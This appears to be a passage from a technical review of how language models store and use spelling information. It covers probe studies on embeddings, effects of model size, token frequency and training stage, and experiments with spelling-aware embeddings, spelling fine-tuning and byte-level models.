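In 2022, Liu and colleagues had already found a strong effect of size over a much wider range of models. When they trained only the part of T5 that produces the output, its spelling accuracy on the most common 1% of English words rose from 14% with 250 million parameters to 66% with 11 billion. They also tested PaLM, a Google model from the same year, with 20 worked examples in the prompt and no fine-tuning. It spelled 84% of these words correctly at 8 billion parameters, 99% at 62 billion and 100% at 540 billion.

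They concluded that a model without access to characters needs more than 100 billion parameters to spell robustly. That threshold was already cautious for English, since the 62-billion-parameter version got at least 97% of words right in every frequency band. It now looks too high, because LLaMA3-8B got 94.4% of tokens right in Hiraoka and Inui's spelling test. The tests differ, but an 8-billion-parameter model would not have scored that well if robust spelling really required more than 100 billion.

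The training text probably explains much of the change. PaLM was trained mostly on English, and its largest version correctly spelled 99% of English words, 89% of Arabic words and 63% of Thai words. Model size can't explain these gaps, since all three results come from the same model, but differences in script and tokenization might.

### Newer open-weight models

Both of these studies measured models' answers, which depend on every layer. Across their 16 models, Acharya and colleagues correlated the logarithm of the number of parameters with probe scores at the word's own tokens and with probe scores at the end of a question about the word, to compare how size affects each.

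| Property | At the word's own tokens | At the end of the question |
|---|---|---|
| Last letter | 0.47 | 0.73 |
| Most frequent letter | −0.05 | 0.72 |

For first letters, the correlation at the word's own tokens was −0.16, and the probes at the end of the question were nearly perfect in every model. None of the correlations at the word's own tokens was statistically significant, though the one for last letters came close (p = 0.066). With only 16 models, a modest effect would be easy to miss.

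The growth with size came from the upper layers. For the last letter, the gain in probe accuracy from asking the question grew by about 13 percentage points with every tenfold increase in parameters. This effect of size disappeared in the first quarter of the network. The probe did better at the word than at the end of the question in Qwen3-0.6B, the smallest model (31 points above the baseline against 26), but it did better at the end of the question in Phi-4, which has 14 billion parameters (43 against 34).

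Small models also often failed to give an answer that the probe could find. With three examples in the prompt, the probe was more accurate than the model's own last-letter answers by an average of 42 points in the three smallest models and 1 point in the three largest. The gap had to narrow somewhat because the probe was already near 100% in the largest models. When Acharya and colleagues used a scale that corrects for this ceiling, the trend was no longer significant.

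These results suggest that the larger Pythia models score higher because they are better at using spelling information, not necessarily because their embeddings store more of it. However, the two studies overlap only between 0.6 and 1 billion parameters, so the spelling information in embeddings could increase up to about that size and then level off. The 16 models also come from seven families with different tokenizers, which could hide a moderate effect of size on the embeddings. Training the same linear probes on the four Pythia embedding tables would help settle whether larger models store more spelling information there.

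The best embedding scores for current models are still those of Acharya and colleagues (roughly 73% of first letters and 78% of last letters) and of Hiraoka and Inui (over 80% of first letters). There seem to be no comparable figures for current models on the older letter-presence test, so the highest length-matched score on that test is still the 84.0% that Sato and Sasano measured for GPT-J.

Much larger open models remain largely unexplored. *Kronecker Embeddings* (2026) examines the embedding tables of six models, including Qwen3-32B, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-OSS-120B, by listing the five nearest neighbours of selected tokens. These lists show which tokens lie close together, but not how many letters a probe could recover. A letter probe would be easy to run on these models, since it requires downloading only the embeddings and not the whole model. The average of GPT-OSS-120B's embeddings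 has a norm of 22, about a hundred times that of the other models. Anyone comparing its tokens by cosine similarity has to subtract this average first, or the shared component may make very different tokens look alike.

### Frequent and rare tokens

Some results suggest that common tokens are easier to spell than rare ones, and others suggest the opposite. One might expect common tokens to be easier because a model updates their embeddings far more often.

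| Study | Model | Items | Test | Easier items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Itzhak and Levy | RoBERTa-Large | single tokens | whole spelling | frequent |
| Kaushal and Mahowald | GPT-J | single tokens | letter presence | rare, slightly |
| Liu and colleagues | T5 | words | whole spelling | less common |
| Liu and colleagues | PaLM 8B | words | whole spelling | most common |
| Ciaccio and colleagues | Pythia | words | string in word | rare |

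Itzhak and Levy divided RoBERTa-Large's vocabulary into five groups of about 10,000 tokens by how often they occurred in the training text. SpellingBee recovered more of the spelling for frequent tokens, with or without the similarity filter. For GPT-J, Kaushal and Mahowald found that letter-presence scores fell by about 0.013 for each unit increase in log frequency. This effect is borderline significant (p = 0.05) and, even if real, too small to matter much in practice.

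Token length alone could produce this disagreement. BPE merges frequent strings first, so frequent tokens tend to be short, and long tokens are much harder to spell exactly. Suppose a probe gets each letter right 84% of the time for a frequent three-letter token and 86% of the time for a rare eight-letter token. If the errors are independent, it spells 0.84³ = 59% of the frequent tokens correctly and only 0.86⁸ = 30% of the rare ones. Frequent tokens would then score higher on whole spellings, while rare ones would score slightly higher on single letters. Itzhak and Levy warn that length and frequency are highly correlated, and that they can't say which matters more.

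The two vocabularies also differed, since SpellingBee had to spell rare symbols, while Kaushal and Mahowald kept only tokens made of ordinary letters.

Length doesn't explain the GPT-J result, though. Those probes also did better on short tokens, which should have given frequent tokens an advantage, so the advantage of rare tokens may be larger when length is held constant. The probes may also have done better on rare tokens because those tokens are more likely to contain letters such as q and x, which were among the easiest to detect. Kaushal and Mahowald report frequency, length and letter separately, so their results can't distinguish these possibilities.

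Tests on words add another complication, because a rare word usually consists of several tokens. Liu and colleagues grouped words by their frequency in web text and measured the percentage that each model spelled correctly.

| Model | Top 1% | 1–10% | 10–20% | 20–30% | Bottom half |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| T5, 11B, output part trained | 66 | 69 | 73 | 68 | 65 |
| T5, 11B, whole model trained | 68 | 85 | 91 | 90 | 90 |
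| PaLM, 8B, prompted | 84 | 62 | 70 | 71 | 69 |
| PaLM, 62B, prompted | 99 | 98 | 97 | 97 | 97 |

The fully trained T5 did much worse on the most common words, since fine-tuning taught it little about words that are single tokens. PaLM 8B did better on the most common words. It had only 20 examples in its prompt, so it could learn little about the spelling of common pieces during the test. T5's difficulty with common words therefore seems to come largely from the fine-tuning, and frequency may help when a model has to rely on what it learned in pretraining. But common words are also shorter, which could explain PaLM's result equally well.

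The Pythia models did better on rare words than on common ones, and the difference was largest when the 1B model was tested on prefixes, roots and suffixes. There, if one correct and one incorrect answer are picked at random, the correct one is for the rarer word about 61% of the time. Ciaccio and colleagues sorted the words into 50 groups by frequency and found that the models did better on groups whose words had more tokens on average. The rank correlation was 0.63 for the smallest model and 0.85 for the largest. The models scored lowest on words that were single tokens.

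Token boundaries probably help more than rarity does. If the tokenizer splits "consciously" into consci + ous + ly, a question about "ously" stays in the test because no token or sequence of tokens in the word matches the single token "ously". But a model that has learned that ous + ly is equivalent to "ously" can still answer without knowing any letters. A single-token word offers no such help. One could separate the effects by comparing frequent and rare single-token words of the same length.

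Uzan and Pinter (2026), in *CharBench*, found that models answering directly did worse on questions about a letter's position when the token containing it was longer. A study of frequency that doesn't hold token length constant may therefore be measuring the effect of length instead.

### When spelling appears in training

Ciaccio and colleagues repeated their test on versions of each Pythia model saved after 0, 1, 4, 16, 32, 512, 1,000, 2,000 and 3,000 training steps, which cover only the first 2% of training. Each step processes about 2 million tokens. At every model size, F1 stayed at or below the baseline through step 32 and had begun to rise by step 512, so the rise began between 64 million and 1 billion tokens into training.

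The models learned the ends of words first. Scores on suffixes rose around steps 512 to 1,000 and levelled off between steps 2,000 and 3,000. Scores on beginnings and middles kept rising after step 3,000 in the three larger models. After that step, the smallest model improved only on the ends of words, mainly on suffixes. This order makes sense if models first learn the endings that mark grammar, which help predict nearly any sentence, and learn other letters later.

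Sato and Sasano tracked the embeddings themselves, using their length-matched letter-presence test. Accuracy for nanoGPT was 61.4% at the first of five checkpoints and 66.7% at the last. For BERT-Tiny, it rose steadily from 55.2% to 60.8% over 18 checkpoints, with slower growth in the second half. Chance accuracy is 50%, so nanoGPT's embeddings had already reached about two-thirds of their final margin over chance by the first checkpoint. If the checkpoints were evenly spaced, that was after roughly 2.6 billion tokens, by which time the Pythia models had also started to improve. These measurements would not show a sudden jump before the first checkpoint.

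In *The Strawberry Problem*, by contrast, Cosma, Rușeți and colleagues (2025) found that accuracy on letter tasks stayed near zero for much of the training and then rose abruptly. They trained small models from scratch on 19 artificial tasks, 12 of which involve letters, such as removing every "r" from a sentence or writing it backwards. Each multi-letter token was a random string of four, six or eight characters, and each sentence consisted of 16 such tokens. Accuracy rose later in training when the vocabulary was larger or the tokens were longer.

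Wider models, which use longer vectors, learned the letter tasks sooner. The table gives the training step at which these tasks emerged for four-character tokens.

| Vocabulary | Width 512 | Width 1,024 | Width 2,048 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8,192 | not within 750,000 steps | 180,000 | 81,000 |
| 16,384 | not within 750,000 steps | 260,000 | 110,000 |

Cosma and colleagues explain the delay with percolation theory, which describes how scattered links in a network join into one large cluster once there are enough of them. In their network, tokens are on one side and characters on the other, and each link is a fact such as "this token contains an r". The model learns the links one by one and starts to generalise once it has learned a critical number. The theory predicts that the number of steps needed is proportional to √(V × K), where V is the size of the vocabulary and K is the number of characters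 per token.

Doubling the vocabulary should then multiply the delay by √2, or about 1.41. The ratios in the table are close to this, at 1.44 for width 1,024 and 1.36 for width 2,048. A simpler theory, in which each token has to appear a fixed number of times in training, predicts a ratio of 2. Two ratios are limited evidence, but the researchers also found that the training curves for different vocabulary sizes lined up when rescaled by the formula.

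The late, sudden rise doesn't really conflict with the early, gradual improvement in the other two studies, for two reasons. The first is that Cosma and colleagues counted an answer as correct only if it matched exactly, and writing 16 four-letter tokens backwards means getting 64 letters right. If errors are independent, a model that gets 90% of letters right produces a perfect answer 0.1% of the time. With 95% of letters right, that rises to 3.8%, and with 99%, to 53%. The researchers set the point of emergence at 0.5% accuracy, which in this example requires getting about 92% of letters right. A model could therefore improve steadily for a long time before its measured accuracy rose noticeably. Cosma and colleagues acknowledge that exact match affects the curves, but cite earlier work in which more lenient measures had turning points at the same time.

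The other reason is that random strings lack most of the clues in ordinary text. Their tokens have no related words, grammatical endings or typical letter sequences, so a model can learn the letters only from tasks that write them out. A model trained on ordinary text can learn that many adverbs contain a y long before it can spell any of them. Such partial knowledge improves scores on the letter-presence and Pythia tests but not on the artificial tasks.

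The only real disagreement is over whether model size affects when spelling knowledge emerges. Ciaccio and colleagues conclude that it doesn't, while Cosma and colleagues found that tripling the parameters, from 45 to 150 million, more than halved the delay. But Ciaccio and colleagues had no Pythia checkpoint between steps 32 and 512, so they could have missed one model starting to improve ten times earlier than another. Chance also affects the timing. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) compares ten Pythia training runs at each size on tasks other than spelling, and finds that the same capability emerged at different times in different runs, but on average earlier in larger models. One run at each size is therefore weak evidence that size makes no difference.

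Cosma and colleagues also expect the large vocabularies of current models to slow the learning of letters. In their test with Wikipedia sentences and the tokenizers of GPT-2 and LLaMA-2, a model with 10 million parameters never learned the letter tasks. By their formula, increasing the vocabulary from 32,000 tokens to 256,000 would multiply the delay by √8, or about 2.8, if the tokens stayed the same length. The longer delay may matter little for a large model trained on trillions of tokens. Hiraoka and Inui recovered far more first letters from the embeddings of Gemma-7B, which has a vocabulary of 256,000 tokens, than from those of Amber-6.7B, which has 32,000.

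## Whether supplying the spelling directly changes anything

Supplying spelling information directly does little for ordinary language modelling but helps more with questions about letters. Researchers have tried training the embeddings to spell in advance, building each embedding partly from letters, training models on the spelling of their tokens, and replacing tokens with single bytes. Even models that receive every letter separately get many questions about letters wrong.

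### Embeddings that can spell before training starts

Itzhak and Levy turned their SpellingBee probe into a training method. They started with random embeddings for RoBERTa-Large's vocabulary and trained them along with the probe, so that the embeddings came to encode the spelling. A fresh probe trained on part of the resulting table spelled 93.5% of the remaining tokens exactly, compared with 31.8% for the ordinary RoBERTa-Large embeddings.

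Next, they trained RoBERTa-Large to fill in masked words in English Wikipedia, once starting from these embeddings and once from random ones. Training lasted 24 hours, or about 16,000 steps. After the first 1,000 steps, the two models' validation losses (the average error on text held back from training) never differed by more than 0.01.

Itzhak and Levy conclude that the model didn't use the spelling in its embeddings. They suggest that the spelling a model picks up by itself may be enough for predicting masked words.

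Another possibility is that training overwrote the spelling information. The rest of the network started out random, so this could have happened before any layer learned to use the information. Training a new probe on the embeddings after language training would distinguish these explanations. A score still near 93.5% would mean the embeddings kept the spelling information but the model didn't use it, while a score near 32% would mean the embeddings lost most of it.

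The model may also have used the spelling without lowering the loss much. If letters matter for one token in 1,000, and knowing them lowers the loss on that token by 1, the average loss falls by only 0.001. Itzhak and Levy didn't test either model on questions about letters, where a difference would be easier to detect.

### Letters as a permanent part of the embedding

*Spelling Bee Embeddings for Language Modeling* proposes a design in which every embedding contains the token's letters throughout training and afterwards. Despite the name, it doesn't involve the SpellingBee probe. The model learns a vector for each of the 256 possible bytes, in addition to the usual vector for each token. The embedding of a token t is the average of two parts,

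e(t) = ½ × [e_token(t) + e_chars(t)],

where e_token is the usual vector and e_chars comes from the token's bytes b₁, b₂, and so on:

e_chars(t) = (1/α) × [R₁(b₁) + R₂(b₂) + … + R₁₆(b₁₆)].

R₁ rotates the first byte's vector, R₂ rotates the second byte's vector further, and so on, so the rotation marks each byte's position. The constant α scales the sum to about the length of the usual vector. The formula ignores bytes after the sixteenth and pads shorter tokens with null bytes.

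Suppose vectors have two entries, each position adds a quarter turn anticlockwise, and α is 2. Let the vector for "o" be (2, 0) and the vector for "n" be (2, 2). If we leave out the null bytes, the tokens "on" and "no" give the following results.

| | "on" | "no" |
|---|---|---|
| First letter, quarter turn | o: (0, 2) | n: (−2, 2) |
| Second letter, half turn | n: (−2, −2) | o: (−2, 0) |
| Sum | (−2, 0) | (−4, 2) |
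| Divided by α | (−1, 0) | (−2, 1) |

If the usual vector for "on" is (0.6, 0.8), the final embedding is the average of (0.6, 0.8) and (−1, 0), which is (−0.2, 0.4). Without the rotations, "on" and "no" would have the same letter sum, (4, 2). In the real models, the rotation affects only the first 64 to 128 entries, out of 1,536 in the largest model, so the rest of e_chars is close to an unordered sum of the letters.

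The researchers trained models with 44 to 816 million parameters on SlimPajama, a large public text collection, using about 20 tokens of text per parameter. For each size, they trained a baseline with ordinary embeddings on the same text in the same order and tuned the learning rate on the baseline. In the largest model, the new embeddings lowered the test loss from 2.912 to 2.897. Across all sizes, the improvement was equivalent to about 8% more computation. It shrank only slightly with more data. In a 106-million-parameter model, the reduction in loss went from 0.025 with the usual amount of text to 0.021 with ten times as much.

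Scores rose on 16 of 19 standard benchmarks, but many of these were too hard for models of this size, so small changes mean little. Accuracy on SciQ, a set of science questions, rose from 67.6% to 71.6%, one of the clearer gains.

The researchers also tested the largest model on spelling, with three worked examples in the prompt.

| Task | Ordinary embeddings | Spelling bee embeddings |
|---|---|---|
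| Count a letter in a word | 12.6% | 27.4% |
| Name the letter at a given position | 10.3% | 16.2% |
| Write a word backwards | 0% | 0% |

The counting score more than doubled, but only to 27.4%. The words had 4 to 10 letters, so few letters occurred more than once. Unless the test balanced the answers, a model could beat that score by always giving the most common answer. On the position task, the baseline did about as well as a model that always answers "e". When asked to write a word backwards, both models repeated it forwards, which requires no knowledge of spelling.

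### Wrong spellings also lower the loss

To find out which parts of the design matter, the researchers retrained the largest model with parts removed or altered.

| Embeddings | Test loss | Share of the full gain |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 2.912 | – |
| Full spelling bee embeddings | 2.897 | 100% |
| Letters without position marking | 2.899 | 87% |
| Letters of a random other token | 2.901 | 73% |
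| First character only | 2.907 | 33% |
| One extra vector shared by all tokens | 2.912 | 0% |
| Letters only, no usual vector | 2.915 | none |

Giving each token the letters of a random other token preserved almost three-quarters of the improvement in loss. Correct spelling therefore lowers the loss by only about 0.004, and a difference that small might not appear again if the training runs were repeated.

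It isn't clear why wrong letters help. One guess is that the byte vectors get far more updates than the vector of any rare token, and that combining them gives each token a useful starting point even when the letters are wrong. A single shared vector also gets many updates but is the same for all tokens, which would explain why it didn't help.

The table covers only the loss. The gains in counting and position probably depend on correct letters, and testing the model on the same questions with shuffled spellings could confirm this.

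### How far the two results conflict

Itzhak and Levy supplied the spelling only once, and training could then erase it. With spelling bee embeddings, the letters remain part of the input, although a model could still learn to ignore them. This difference might explain why only the second method lowered the loss. But the two results are closer than they look, because Itzhak and Levy's limit of 0.01 is larger than the 0.004 that correct spelling contributed in the later study. The comparison is rough, since one loss is for predicting masked words and the other for predicting the next token, but Itzhak and Levy could easily have missed an effect of that size in 2022.

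The two studies also measured different things. Spelling bee embeddings made a much clearer difference to questions about letters than to the loss, and the 2022 experiment had no such questions. Together, the results suggest that models learn about as much spelling as they need to predict ordinary text, but not enough to count letters or find their positions.

### Training a model to recite its tokens

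Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Character-Level Understanding in LLMs through Token Internal Structure Learning*, kept the embedding design unchanged and added spelling exercises to the training data. In their method, Token Internal Position Awareness (TIPA), the model lists a token's letters in reverse with their positions. For "girl", the answer is 4: l, 3: r, 2: i, 1: g. Reverse order forces the model to start with the token's length, whereas in forward order it could count up from 1 without first determining the length.

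They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on a standard set of conversations, with and without spelling exercises covering the tokenizer's vocabulary. Covering the vocabulary avoids the problem Liu and colleagues had with T5, which learned little from spelling practice about tokens that weren't in the exercises. The scores below are averages over eight test sets in seven languages.

| Task | Without TIPA | With TIPA |
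|---|---|---|
| Count a given character | 34.6% | 38.6% |
| Give the length of a text | 24.5% | 31.6% |
| Count the different characters | 9.3% | 18.7% |

The gains are real but modest for a model trained to spell its whole vocabulary. They would probably be larger if missing spelling information were the main obstacle. However, the model may not have learned the exercises well, so it would help to know how accurately it could spell its tokens afterwards.

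Xu and colleagues also tested TIPA on correcting Chinese text, where the model had to give the position of each wrong character. The position Qwen2.5-7B gave matched the character it reported only 4.0% of the time. Ordinary fine-tuning on the task raised this to 79.5%, and adding TIPA raised it to 84.7%, so most of the improvement came from the ordinary fine-tuning.

This experiment used LoRA, which leaves a model's original weights unchanged and trains small additions to them, usually in the layers and not in the embedding table. If that was the case here, the embeddings contained the same information before and after training. The layers must then have learned either to extract letters the embeddings already encoded or to supply the letters themselves, so the improvement doesn't show that the embeddings lacked this information.

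### How much tokenization explains

A model could count letters even though tokenization hides them. *Understanding LLM Failures* (2026) points out that a letter's count in a text is the sum of its counts in the tokens. GPT-4's tokenizer splits "strawberry" into str + aw + berry, which contain one, zero and two r's. A model that had learned the count for each token would only have to add those counts.

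Finding a letter's position takes more information than counting letters. The model needs the lengths of the earlier tokens and the letter's place within its own token, and probes have the most difficulty recovering that kind of order from embeddings. Long tokens should therefore cause more trouble with positions than with counts.

Uzan and Pinter found this pattern in *CharBench*, which they built from 175,000 strings of 4 to 10 characters. They tested seven models released by the end of 2024 and correlated whether each answer was right with properties of the word and its tokens. The correlations below are for GPT-4o, the best of the seven.

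| Task | Average accuracy | GPT-4o accuracy | Correlation with number of tokens | Correlation with length of the letter's token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Count a given letter | 77.3% | 89.5% | 0.01 | – |
| Count the different letters | 48.0% | 65.5% | −0.11 | – |
| Find a letter's first position | 43.6% | 64.7% | 0.06 | −0.25 |
| Find a letter's last position | 32.4% | 63.1% | 0.02 | −0.26 |

For position questions, the length of the token containing the letter was the best predictor of GPT-4o's errors, but its correlation with correctness was −0.25, which accounts for only about 6% of the variation.

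The near-zero correlations for counting are weaker evidence that tokenization doesn't matter. Longer words are harder and also tend to have more tokens, so the added difficulty could cancel out any benefit from dividing a word more finely. *Orthographic Constraint Satisfaction and Human Difficulty Alignment in Large Language Models* (2025) avoids this problem by comparing words of the same length in word puzzles. The number of tokens made a significant difference only for words of five or six letters, and word length mattered more overall.

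The counting scores may also overstate what the models can do. If most of the letters in the questions occur once, a model that always answers "1" scores well, however the words are tokenized. Mistral-7B got 71.7% right, but its errors were concentrated on letters that occur more often (a correlation of −0.53). On a test that balanced the answers between 1, 2 and 3, Datta and colleagues reported near-chance scores, including for models with 7 to 9 billion parameters.

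### Models that receive every letter

The most direct test is to remove subword tokens altogether. *Bolmo* (Minixhofer, Murray and colleagues, 2025) converted Olmo 3 7B, a subword model, into one that takes bytes as input and groups them internally. It then compared the converted model with byte-level models that other groups had trained from scratch, using the letter and word tasks in *CUTE*.

| Model | Input | *CUTE* |
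|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 7B | subword tokens | 56.9% |
| Bolmo 7B | bytes | 78.6% |
| TFree-Hat 7B | bytes | 54.2% |
| BLT 7B | bytes | 52.3% |
| EvaByte 6.5B | bytes | 50.8% |

Bolmo's training data included 75 million tokens of *CUTE*-style exercises, which must account for some of its lead. But Bolmo still beat a version of Olmo 3 that had trained further on the same data, so the bytes helped too. Access to letters isn't enough by itself, since the other three models all did worse than the subword model, which had probably trained on much more text.

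In *One Byte, One Token*, Zhang, Tong and colleagues (2026) reduced Qwen3.8-27B's vocabulary from 248,320 entries to 384, so that every byte is a token, and continued training without adding new layers. The original and modified models then answered the *CUTE* questions without reasoning first.

| Task | Subword version | Byte version |
|---|---|---|
| Spell a word | 100% | 100% |
| Say whether a word contains a letter | 83.8% | 94.0% |
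| Delete a letter | 67.5% | 82.8% |
| Replace a letter | 37.2% | 71.2% |
| Insert a letter | 21.2% | 44.2% |
| Swap two letters | 11.0% | 22.5% |

The subword version could spell every word in the test, so its weights encoded the spellings. It still did much worse than the byte version at editing letters, which suggests that it had trouble using this information without writing the letters out. Some of the byte version's lead could come from extra training that the subword version didn't receive. Even with access to separate letters, the byte version couldn't reliably do the harder tasks, and it failed more than three-quarters of the time when asked to swap two letters.

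Reasoning before answering removed most of the difference. Over all 14 *CUTE* tasks, the subword version rose from 75.2% to 89.4% and the byte version from 84.0% to 91.2%. The byte version might have scored higher if it hadn't reached the output limit on about half of the questions in two tasks. Reasoning lets the subword version spell a word out before answering, so for a model that spells this well, the main disadvantage of not receiving individual letters as input is the extra text it has to write, often hundreds or thousands of tokens per question.
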